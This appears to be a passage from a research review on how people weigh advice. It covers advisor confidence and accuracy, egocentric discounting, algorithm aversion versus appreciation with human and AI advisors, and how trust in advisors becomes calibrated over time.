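The students may have had a simpler reason for preferring the more extreme advisor. Suppose one advisor always says 75% and the other always says 90%, and both are right in the same 18 of 24 cases. The first is perfectly calibrated and has a lower average squared error (0.19 against 0.21). But someone who compares them case by case will find the second closer to the outcome three times out of four, whenever both are right. Price and Stone acknowledge a related possibility, that participants found the more extreme advisor's judgments easier to tell apart.

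Sah and colleagues varied an advisor's confidence and accuracy separately. In their second study, 377 participants, mostly students, guessed the weights of five people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. A fictional advisor, who had supposedly seen full-body pictures, named a ten-pound range for each weight and stated how sure he was. Confident advisors said 85% to 100%, and unconfident ones said 25% to 35%. Some advisors at each confidence level were right every time, and others were wrong every time, naming a range two to four away from the correct one.

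After each photograph, one group of participants learned how accurate the advisor had been. A second group never learned this, and a third could buy the information with a lottery ticket. The table gives the average weight participants placed on the advice.

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
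| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, participants weighted advisors by accuracy, giving accurate ones a weight of 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53. Without feedback, they could not detect accuracy and weighted advisors by confidence instead.

Participants responded to confidence roughly as they should have if the advisors' claims had been true. If errors follow a normal curve, an advisor who is 95% sure of a ten-pound range is claiming a typical error of about 2.6 pounds, and one who is 30% sure is claiming about 13. For a participant whose own typical error is 20 pounds, the best weights on the advice would be 0.98 and 0.70, close to the actual weights of 0.93 and 0.60. But the researchers had assigned confidence without regard to accuracy, so it was useless as a guide.

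The same study contains some of the best evidence that stated trust has little effect on whether people take advice. Participants rated their advisor's credibility on six items, including whether they trusted him. A confident, accurate advisor received an average rating of 4.41 when participants could see that he was accurate and 3.54 when they couldn't, but the weights they gave his advice (0.84 and 0.89) did not differ significantly. Across the whole study, the ratings correlated with the weights at only 0.20, even though one of the six items asked participants whether they had taken the advice. However, the correlation was 0.44 in the first study, and Sah and colleagues note that the weights may be the less reliable measure, which would make any correlation with them look smaller.

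Confidence also made people less likely to check the advice. When feedback was for sale, 53% of those with an unconfident advisor bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Among participants who never bought feedback, the confident advisor's advice had a weight of 0.83 and the unconfident advisor's 0.42. Among those who did, the weights were almost identical. The comparison between buyers and non-buyers is weaker evidence, because participants chose whether to buy and the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

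An advisor who gains when people follow him therefore has a reason to sound surer than he is. Van Zant (2021) uses the term strategic overconfidence for advisors who deliberately express more confidence than people who make the same judgments in private. Van Zant describes a common explanation, which is that people reward confident advisors and punish overconfidence too little. In the free-feedback group, participants rated an advisor who was confident and wrong lower than one who was hesitant and wrong (2.39 against 2.98), but they did not give overconfident advice significantly less weight. Outside the laboratory, an advisor may avoid even the lower rating because, as Sah and colleagues observe, political candidates and management consultants often make predictions that are too vague to check or take too long to come true. Confident wording could also lead people to give an AI system's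 advice too much weight, whether or not anyone intended it to.

In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers consider moderately confident advisors more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation makes certainty plausible. An advisor who makes several predictions can also seem more expert by lowering his average confidence, if his confidence varies more from one prediction to the next. This makes sense, since someone who is 90% sure about every football match has probably not looked closely at any of them. Price and Stone's third experiment seems to conflict with these findings, because the students who most enjoyed thinking hard tended to prefer the extreme advisor. But people can enjoy thinking without being reflective in Palmeira and Heath's sense, so the two results may be compatible.

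### Descriptions of the advisor

The broadest evidence on signs of quality comes from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which combined 346 average weights from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. It covers little work after February 2020, when the database search was done. The overall weight of advice was 39%. It was 32% when the advisor's description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality, such as "expert".

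When Bailey and colleagues tested several possible influences together, only these descriptions had a unique effect on the overall weight. Age, gender and culture had no detectable effect. But the tests for gender and culture compared whole samples, using the percentage of women in each and a score for how individualist its country was. If women take more advice than men within each study, such a comparison can easily miss it. For age, only two studies had participants under 18 and only one had participants over 65.

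The decision-maker's own uncertainty also seems to matter. When the description of the advisor was neutral, people moved 35% of the way to the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as sales forecasts. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people doubt their own knowledge more on uncertain questions. They also suggest that people may treat agreement as the standard when a question has no single right answer. If so, following advice would be sensible even for someone who doesn't doubt her own knowledge.

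People give advice from an unknown advisor almost as little weight as advice from a poor one (37% and 32%). Bailey and colleagues treat the two figures as equivalent, although the difference was just significant (p = 0.037) when they analysed several influences together. They explain the similarity by risk aversion, meaning that people are more concerned about the danger of bad advice than the possible benefit of good advice. The advantage of a favourable description may be smaller than it looks, because a standard correction for unpublished studies lowers the weight to 41% for high-quality descriptions and 36% for neutral ones. However, a separate test found no significant publication bias in either group.

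Two features of the analysis limit its use in the dispute about trust. First, Bailey and colleagues could determine the advice's actual accuracy for only 35% of the weights, so they left actual accuracy out of the joint analysis, though it did predict advice-taking on its own. Their statement that perceived accuracy uniquely predicted advice-taking while actual accuracy did not is therefore not based on testing the two together. Second, and more importantly, studies of this type rarely measure how trustworthy, likeable or similar to themselves people find the advisor, and in 111 of the 129 samples participants dealt with the advisor only through a computer. The descriptions were thus the only unique predictor among the influences that researchers had recorded, and these did not include the advisor's motives.

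### Why people favour their own estimates

Decision-makers gave advice a weight of less than one half even when the advisor was described favourably. Advice from an expert whose typical error is half the decision-maker's deserves a weight of 0.8. Giving advice less weight than it deserves is called egocentric discounting, and researchers disagree about its cause.

Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, attribute people's tendency to favor their own estimates over an advisor's to a difference in access to reasons. An outsider might see the two estimates as equally credible, but the decision-maker knows why she gave her own answer and knows much less about the advisor's reasons, so hers seems better supported. Someone who is guessing has few reasons for her own answer, so this explanation is consistent with Bailey and colleagues' report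 that people take more advice when a question is hard or when they say they know little about it.

In Yaniv and Milyavsky's first experiment, 170 students estimated the dates of 24 historical events. They then saw two, four or eight estimates from other students and could revise their answers. Accurate answers earned a bonus. The students gained a good deal from the advice, but they tended to ignore the opinions furthest from their own. It is a good policy to ignore opinions that are far from the consensus, but not those that are merely far from one's own guess. Suppose a student answers 1750, and four others answer 1760, 1820, 1830 and 1840. If she drops the two dates furthest from hers and averages the rest with her own, she gets 1777. If she drops the two dates furthest from the middle value of 1820, one of which is her own, she gets 1830.

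The students were in effect judging the advice by their own answers, which works badly for anyone whose own answer is far from correct. Still, Schultze and colleagues found that people do not simply disregard advice that is far from their own estimates. They gave it less weight than advice at a moderate distance, but the further away the advice was, the more their estimates moved in absolute terms.

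Another explanation is that people want autonomy, and following advice may make them feel less independent or less capable. If so, people in individualist countries might discount advice more, but Bailey and colleagues found no such pattern. However, they cite research suggesting that people in these countries also trust others more, which could cancel the effect. People might also be expected to discount advice less when they choose to receive it, since advice they asked for should threaten their independence less. Bailey and colleagues found no difference between optional and imposed advice, but fewer than 5% of the studies had examined optional advice.

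*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, considers whether people bring general expectations about the value of advice into the laboratory. In everyday life, some advisors are careless or have something to gain from misleading others, and discounting advice helps protect against them. The formula for the best weight shows that a small risk is enough to justify this. Suppose the decision-maker and the advisor each have a typical error of 1, but there is a 10% chance that the advisor's estimate is also off by 3 in a direction the decision-maker can't predict. The average squared bias is 0.1 × 3² = 0.9, which lowers the best weight on the advice from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 1 + 0.9), or 0.34.

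The figures are invented, so the closeness of 0.34 to the weights people actually give is not evidence that they reason this way. But if this kind of caution does explain egocentric discounting, people give strangers' advice little weight partly out of distrust. Egocentric discounting would then support the trust view, even though it seems to have little to do with trust.

### What the two views still disagree about

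When an experimenter introduces an advisor as an expert, participants expect his advice to be accurate, and that expectation is trust in competence. An advisor's confidence also creates this trust, in so far as people take confident advisors to be more knowledgeable. So on competence, the two views largely describe the same belief. Bonaccio and Dalal's participants cared more about an advisor's expertise than about his confidence, which is consistent with people using confidence mainly as a substitute for information about expertise.

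The disagreement is about motives and relationships. Suppose a decision-maker knows that two advisors are equally accurate, but one of them shares her values or has treated her generously. If signs of quality decide acceptance, she should give their advice the same weight, but if personal trust has its own influence, she should favour the advisor she feels closer to.

The competence-and-motives experiment with government and consumer advisors favours the second prediction, because participants who had seen both advisors' errors still relied more on the one who shared their values. The trust-game experiments also favour it. When Haran and Weisel adjusted for how accurate participants thought the advisors were, advisors who had shown trust still had more influence in three of the four experiments. But imperfect measurement is a problem here too, this time in the opposite direction. Participants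 rated an advisor's accuracy with a single number at the end, which may capture only part of what they believed while using his advice. If so, the adjustment removes only part of the effect of perceived competence, and the rest can look like an effect of the relationship.

Relationships may matter more at an earlier stage, when people decide whom to ask. Carnegie Mellon University's *When Choosing an Adviser, People Value Positivity Over Expertise* (2020) describes research in which people were more likely to choose an adviser who was positive towards them than one with expertise in their field. Studies using the judge-advisor system usually don't measure this choice, because the experimenter supplies the advisor. Goodwill could still determine whose advice people hear, even if the weight they give that advice depended entirely on signs of quality.

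Social pressure is a difficulty for both views. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, cite earlier experiments in which advisors disclosed a conflict of interest and some people then felt pressed to follow advice they did not trust. In such cases, people accept advice because of their relationship with the advisor, without trusting the advice or believing it is good. Social pressure also undermines the common practice of measuring trust by the weight of advice. *Psychology of advisor choice*, another chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, gives the usual justification for this practice, that participants want to perform well and do so by following the more trustworthy advisor. That assumes they follow advice only to be accurate, which is what the two sides disagree about.

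An experiment could separate the two views by holding perceived accuracy constant. Participants would see each advisor's full record, for example that 70 of his last 100 estimates were within 10% of the truth. Before seeing his next estimate, they would say how accurate they expected it to be. Each advisor would have treated the participant generously, neutrally or badly in an unrelated task, and would express his advice confidently or hesitantly. He would have given the advice before knowing who would receive it, and would earn money only for accuracy, so participants would have no reason to treat his earlier behaviour as a sign of bias. They would give their final answers in private, to remove any pressure to be polite.

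If generosity affects acceptance only by making an advisor seem more accurate, its effect should disappear among participants who expect the same accuracy from all the advisors. If the effect persists, personal trust influences acceptance separately from expected accuracy, and a comparison with the neutral advisors would show whether good treatment raises acceptance or bad treatment lowers it. The effect of confidence should also shrink when participants can see the advisors' record, unless people respond to a confident manner out of habit.

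Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Haran and Weisel came close to it, but they had no neutral advisor and asked about accuracy only after participants had used the advice. Bonaccio varied expertise, confidence and intentions within a single study. A combined experiment would need to be fairly large. Haran and Weisel found effects of about 0.6 standard deviations. If half of that remained with perceived accuracy held constant, a comparison of two groups would need about 175 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

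## Whether people give AI advice too little weight or too much

Simple statistical formulas often predict better than people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite a review of 136 studies on human health and behaviour in which formulas beat human forecasters by 10% on average. Yet experts were sceptical when the psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues showed them such results in the 1950s. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, describe how this and similar anecdotes led to a general belief that people distrust algorithms, decades before anyone tested it.

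Some experiments show algorithm aversion, in which people give an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good human advice, and others show the opposite, algorithm appreciation. The original experiments on both sides used advice from statistical models or averages, years before most people had used a chatbot.

### Watching a model make mistakes

In the first of five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They read details of real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model predicted the same ranks from the same data.

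The experimenters varied what people saw before the main task. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answers, another saw the model's forecasts with the true answers, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

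People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model was off by about 22 percentiles on average, so anyone who watched it for 15 rounds saw many mistakes. Confidence in the model was about 2.6 on a five-point scale among people who had watched it and 3.1 among those who hadn't. People's own forecasts were off by more, about 27 percentiles, but seeing those errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

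The effect also appeared when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so it isn't just a reluctance to give up one's own judgment. It appeared too when people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, a task in which human errors were about twice as large as the model's. The larger of the two airline experiments, with 1,036 people, also measured participants' beliefs about the model and themselves.

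| Airline task | Actual | Expected by people with no experience | Expected by people who had seen both |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the model ranks exactly right, out of 50 | 6.0 | 30.4 | 15.8 |
| States the participant ranks exactly right | 2.2 | 16.7 | 8.6 |
| Model's average error, in ranks | 4.3 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Participant's average error, in ranks | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.3 |

People who had not seen the model work greatly overestimated how often it would be exactly right, so some loss of confidence was justified. But they estimated its average error fairly well, and better than people who had watched it work. The experienced group estimated their own average error almost perfectly, but they put the model's advantage at less than two ranks when it was four.

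Among participants in this experiment who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would, 55% of those who had seen it perform still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. Participants had to bet on either the model or themselves and couldn't move part of the way towards the model's forecast, so these experiments show which forecaster people prefer but not how much weight they would give the model as an advisor.

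### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) hired 180 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and let them use as much or as little of an AI's advice as they liked. For each chest X-ray, the radiologists gave the probability that a disease was present and said whether they would treat or follow up.

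The radiologists saw X-rays either alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities, or both. The AI dated from 2019 and was trained on more than 250,000 X-rays. Some radiologists read the same cases in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare one person's judgment with and without the AI. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinions of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answers.

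The AI was more accurate than almost two thirds of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though the radiologists moved their probabilities significantly towards the AI's. The predictions improved their diagnoses when the AI was confident, meaning that its probability was close to zero or one, and made them worse when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help the radiologists.

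Extra information should not make someone worse off on average if she combines it correctly with what she already knows. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes that would produce this pattern. In the model that fit best, the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own judgment, although the two were correlated. Ignoring the correlation can do harm, whereas giving the AI too little weight could by itself only reduce the benefit. If the AI misreads the same shadow as the radiologist, she will take its prediction as independent confirmation of her reading.

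An invented example shows how the two mistakes combine. Suppose the radiologist is estimating a number instead of making a diagnosis, her typical error is 1, and her errors have a correlation of one half with the AI's. She works out the best weight for the AI's estimate as if their errors were independent, then gives it only half that weight. If the AI's typical error is 0.5, she gives its estimate a weight of 0.4 when she should use the AI's estimate alone. If its typical error is 2, she gives its estimate a weight of 0.1 when she should ignore it.

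| Expected squared error | AI's typical error is 0.5 | AI's typical error is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Radiologist with AI | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| AI alone | 0.25 | 4.00 |

In the first case the AI helps her, but she would do better to let it decide, and in the second she would do better without it. Agarwal and colleagues similarly concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most real cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, especially since the radiologists took longer when they had the AI's predictions.

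The experiment is good evidence that experts can give a machine's advice too little weight, but not that they do so out of algorithm aversion, because the radiologists never received a second opinion from a human colleague. People usually discount human advice too, so the radiologists might have given a colleague's reading just as little weight.

### The same advice with a different label

Logg and colleagues compared algorithms with human advisors by changing only the label on the advice. They asked 202 people to guess the weight of a man in a photograph. Everyone then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which the experimenters described either as the average estimate of earlier participants or as the output of an algorithm that had used those estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

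People gave the figure more weight when it came from "an algorithm", and the same happened in other tasks.

| Task | Participants | Weight when labelled "algorithm" | Weight when labelled as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a man in a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next position of songs in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Photograph again, with one other person as the human advisor | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

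Before they knew the outcome of the dating experiment, 119 specialist researchers predicted that participants would give advice labeled as human 0.14 more weight than advice labeled as coming from an algorithm, but participants gave it about 0.1 less.

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either a person or an algorithm. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants. However, this comparison covered only three forecasts, and the advice on one was badly wrong, because it gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened. With different questions, giving the advice little weight might not have made the professionals' forecasts less accurate.

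These results show that people preferred algorithms, but not that anyone trusted algorithms too much. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was nearly perfect, and even people who thought it came from an algorithm moved their estimates less than halfway towards it.

### What could explain the different results

Dietvorst and colleagues let people see the model's errors, while Logg and colleagues gave no feedback on accuracy. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or were indifferent in the groups that had not seen it perform, so the two sets of results are compatible. People may start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see them fail. But Logg and colleagues cite 1999 work by Dijkstra in which people continued to favour an expert system, an early type of advice software, after seeing it make mistakes.

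People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgment the alternative is. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Both groups were equally confident in the algorithm, but people were more confident in the human estimate when it was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore the ordinary tendency to favour one's own judgment, which also affects how people treat advice from humans.

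AI advice fares worse in comparison with an expert's advice than with a peer's. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes a 2021 study in which people imagined that they had a tumour, or an investment portfolio full of oil companies, and had to choose between acting at once and waiting a year. They moved further towards a human expert's advice than towards an AI's. The gap was wider for the tumour because people moved further towards the doctor than towards the financial adviser, while they moved about equally far towards the AI in both cases. They also said that they trusted medical professionals more. People can therefore seem more averse to AI in one field than in another only because they think more highly of the human experts in that field.

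These decisions were imaginary. A 2024 preprint by Logg and Schlund, cited in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, proposes in its title that the difference between hypothetical and real judgments is a simple way to reconcile the two effects. Logg's earlier experiments fit that explanation because they used real estimates, mostly with a prize for accuracy. But Dietvorst's participants also bet real money, so it can't explain the effect of seeing errors.

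Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, cite research by Castelo and colleagues in which aversion to algorithms was stronger in subjective tasks than in objective ones. But in Logg's experiments, labeling advice as coming from an algorithm increased the weight participants gave it by 0.15 for estimates of a man's weight, 0.16 for song positions and 0.12 for romantic attraction. If subjectivity mattered much, the increase for attraction should have been much smaller. Participants may have accepted the algorithm's advice on attraction because they were predicting a fictional stranger's taste. They might have been less willing to let an algorithm tell them whom they would like themselves.

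### ChatGPT, fellow students and linguists

Fu and Hanaki's own experiments at the University of Osaka suggest that results can also change with the year of the experiment. Students read 30 Japanese news articles. People had written ten, an early language model called GPT-2 had generated ten, and the other ten began with human text and continued with GPT-2's. For each article, the students estimated what percentage a human had written, saw someone else's estimate, and answered again. They did not learn how accurate anyone had been until the end.

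In the main experiment, 87 students took part in sessions in November 2023 and October 2024. Those who received estimates from ChatGPT (GPT-4) gave them an average weight of 0.59, compared with 0.33 among those who received estimates from other students. The preference for AI was about twice as large as in Logg's experiments, even though one might have expected people to doubt AI at this task, since commercial AI detectors are known for mistaking human writing for AI text.

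In 2025 Fu and Hanaki ran more sessions, with 133 students and a new group of advisors, university linguists.

| Source of advice | Sessions | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 0.59 |
| Students in the same session | 2023–24 | 0.33 |
| Linguists | 2025 | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 0.51 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 0.32 |

In 2025, students relied more on the linguists than on ChatGPT. Comparing the linguists with the first ChatGPT group gives the opposite result, but the comparison within 2025 is fairer because the students took part in the same year and followed the same procedure. In both periods, students relied much more on ChatGPT than on each other.

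Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text may have changed over time. The 2025 students used ChatGPT on more days a week than the earlier students, so they may have seen more of its mistakes, much as Dietvorst's participants had seen an algorithm make mistakes. But a difference of 0.09 between groups of 45 and 42 students is thin evidence of a trend, and the groups also differed in procedure. The 2025 students said before the task whether they expected AI or humans to do better at it, while the earlier students said so afterwards. Their answers did not differ significantly between the two periods, so if trust in ChatGPT fell, the change appeared in students' behaviour but not clearly in their answers.

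### What the meta-analyses found

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, is the broadest attempt to reconcile the results. It combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The researchers wanted to explain why the 2015 work on aversion conflicted with the 2019 work on appreciation, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*.

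They proposed that people prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for personalisation, meaning attention to what is particular about the individual case. When both conditions held, the pooled effect favoured AI, with d = 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). When either failed, it favoured humans, with d = −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). If responses follow a normal curve, the average person judging an AI is more favourable than about 61% of people judging a human in the first case, but only 31% in the second.

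This fits some details of the older experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to compare themselves with the model on particular skills. In the business school task, people thought humans were better at treating each student individually. They saw no such advantage in the airline task, presumably because few people think a state needs individual attention.

Qin and colleagues also tested several moderators, which are features of a study that go with a larger or smaller effect. Appreciation was more pronounced:

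- for physical robots than for algorithms without a body
- for attitudes than for behaviour
- when each participant judged only an AI or only a human, rather than both
- in countries with low unemployment

Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use, but this is hard to interpret because these countries differ from others in many other ways. The difference between attitudes and behaviour is more relevant to advice. If people speak better of AI than they act towards it, surveys of trust in AI will overstate how much they rely on it.

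Much of this literature concerns whether people like or choose AI, a broader question than how far they follow its advice. In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of customers who dealt with robots, chatbots and algorithms, and found that customers may be sceptical of automated agents and still value their performance. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, which separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. Someone who only rates a chatbot's medical advice loses nothing if it is wrong, so her rating may not reliably predict what she would do as the patient.

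### When a human advisor uses AI

People often receive AI advice through a human professional. For example, a patient sees a doctor's report without knowing how far the doctor followed the software. Both the patient's trust in the doctor and the doctor's trust in the AI then affect how much influence the AI has.

Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting another person. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI corrects a human advisor in front of the person he is advising. Online, 157 participants played a student choosing next semester's courses with an academic advisor. They could not check his guidance.

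In half the versions, the student picked a course that broke the rules, and the advisor missed it at first. The advisor then found the mistake himself in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the AI. In the other versions, all the student's choices were valid. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule.

Participants trusted the advisor less when he had missed an error. They rated his expertise, integrity and benevolence lower, and said they were less likely to use him again. But they did not trust the AI more when it had caught the error. The AI's presence also did not significantly change how they rated the advisor. Trust in him fell most when he worked alone and least when the AI monitored him automatically, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

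The AI was never wrong in any version, so participants who saw it catch nothing had no reason to think badly of it, which makes its lack of credit less surprising. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's perfect record may have limited how much trust in it could vary. The comparison between advisors was also uneven, since those in the error-free versions had no mistake to miss. Because participants had to follow the guidance, the experiment measured their stated trust and intentions and can't show whether they would have accepted more or less of the advice.

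The result is still mildly encouraging for advisors because, in contrast to the 2013 finding, there was no sign that they lost trust simply by using AI. But the 2013 study compared consulting an algorithm with consulting a person, whereas Kim and colleagues compared it with consulting nobody.

### Why a preference doesn't show whether the weight is right

Aversion and appreciation describe whether people prefer a human or an AI advisor. Over-reliance and under-reliance depend on how accurate the advice is. Someone can therefore prefer AI advice and still give it too little weight.

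In a further experiment by Logg and colleagues, 671 people estimated something from a picture. Some received the estimate of one person, drawn at random from 314 earlier participants, and others received an algorithm's estimate based on all 314. They gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, which is algorithm appreciation. But one person's estimate should get a weight of about 0.5, and the average of 314 equally good estimates should get 314/315, or almost 1. (This holds even if everyone shares the same misconception, because the decision-maker's own estimate contains it too.) The weights were too low by 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm, so people underused the algorithm far more even though they preferred its advice.

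In the main Osaka experiment, students' first estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and the estimates they received from ChatGPT or from each other were off by about 28. Both kinds of advice were therefore about as accurate as the students' own estimates and deserved roughly equal weight. When two unbiased estimates are equally accurate, the best weight for each is one half, even if their errors are correlated.

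| Advice | Weight it received | Weight it deserved |
|---|---|---|
| Logg: one other person | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Logg: algorithm based on 314 people | 0.34 | almost 1 |
| Osaka 2023–24: another student | 0.33 | about 0.5 |
| Osaka 2023–24: ChatGPT | 0.59 | about 0.5 |

People showed algorithm appreciation in both experiments, but they gave the algorithm far too little weight in one and gave ChatGPT slightly too much in the other. In Osaka, the weight students gave each other's advice was further from the ideal than the weight they gave ChatGPT's. In 2025, students gave the most weight to the linguists, whose estimates were off by about 31 points, slightly more than ChatGPT's. Fu and Hanaki caution against comparing the linguists' accuracy with the other advisors', because the linguists were not paid for accuracy. The students did not know that, however, and would have done slightly better to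 favour ChatGPT.

A person can be averse to AI advice and still rely on it too much. Suppose that someone gives an AI's estimate a weight of 0.3 and a human's 0.5 when combining either one with her own estimate, and that both advisors' typical errors are twice as large as hers. If the errors are independent, the best weight for either advisor is 0.2, so she gives the AI less weight than an equally accurate human but still more than she should.

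Many people now have more than one AI to ask. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) gave 69 participants forecasting problems about running a city, with advice that supposedly came from a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When participants saw both AI recommendations, they gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. That would be ideal if all three estimates were equally accurate and had independent errors. If the two AI systems always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing to the first, and participants should give their own forecast half the weight.

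In some rounds, participants had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's advice, and some never did. An experiment that shows everyone the advice misses this behavior, so it may overstate how much an AI influences people outside the laboratory.

People can give an AI's advice a weight that matches its accuracy on average and still give it the wrong weight in most individual cases. The radiologists needed to follow the AI more closely when it was confident and less closely when it was uncertain. Trusting it more in all cases, or less in all cases, would have helped with only one of these.

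## Whether trust comes to match the advisor's accuracy

People who give an advisor too much or too little weight could learn to do better. Someone who consults the same colleague or chatbot for months will see some of the advice turn out well and some badly. If she adjusts correctly, her trust becomes calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the advisor's accuracy. Her initial preference for humans or AI then matters less. But she can learn only from the outcomes she finds out about, and she often finds out very little.

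### Learning from the correct answers

The simplest way to judge an advisor is to compare his advice with the truth. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports four studies of how people take advice and how advisors acquire a reputation. Three measured the weight people gave the advice, and the fourth measured how much they would pay for it. People formed an opinion of an advisor quickly but revised it unevenly, which implies that an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than he gains one.

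It can be reasonable for an error to lower trust more than a right answer raises it. Suppose an advisor on yes-or-no questions is either an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time, and the decision-maker thinks both equally likely. A right answer multiplies the odds that the advisor is an expert by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After one error, the advisor needs three right answers to bring the odds back to at least even. Experts rarely make errors here, so an error is strong evidence that the advisor isn't one. In a field where even experts are usually wrong, a right answer should count for more than a wrong one.

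Learning how accurate an advisor is takes time, even with perfect feedback. If one advisor is right 80% of the time and another 60%, then after ten questions each, the worse advisor will have the better record about one time in ten, and they will be tied about one time in eight. It takes longer to tell two good advisors apart. A system that is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly. One that is right 95% of the time makes five times as many errors and still has a 36% chance. Someone who has checked 20 answers and found no mistakes can't be confident which of the two she is using.

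### Learning from agreement with one's own answers

A decision-maker who never learns the correct answers can still judge an advisor by comparing his advice with her own answers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people do this using an "agreement-in-confidence heuristic". Under this heuristic, if she is sure of an answer and the advisor disagrees, she concludes that he is probably wrong and trusts him less. If she is unsure, she learns little about him from his disagreement, so she adjusts her trust less.

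A short calculation shows why this can work. On two-choice questions, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the decision-maker is right with probability a and the advisor with probability b, and their errors are independent, then

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)b

A decision-maker who is right more than half the time will agree more often with a more accurate advisor. If she is right 70% of the time, she will agree with an advisor who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%. If she takes these agreement rates for the advisors' accuracy, she will underestimate both advisors but rank them correctly.

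She can rank the advisors more easily if she takes her own confidence into account. Suppose she is sure of her answer on half the questions, where she is right 90% of the time, and guesses on the rest. When she is sure, she agrees with the better advisor 74% of the time and with the worse one 58%. This 16-point gap is twice the gap across all questions. When she guesses, she agrees with each advisor half the time, so those questions don't help her tell which one is better.

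All this assumes that the advisor's errors are independent of the participant's. In one of their experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung created advisors whose errors were related to the participant's. If a participant answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, two of these advisors would each agree with her on 55 of those 70. On the 30 questions she got wrong, one advisor would repeat her mistake 25 times and the other 5 times.

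| Advisor | Right answers out of 100 | Agreements with her out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, more accurate | 80 | 62 |
| Independent, less accurate | 60 | 54 |
| Rarely makes her mistakes | 80 | 60 |
| Usually makes her mistakes | 60 | 80 |

If she judges the last two advisors by agreement, she will prefer the one who is less accurate than she is over the one who could have corrected 25 of her 30 mistakes. Her confidence won't protect her if the mistakes she shares with the less accurate advisor come from a common misconception, because she may be surest of those answers.

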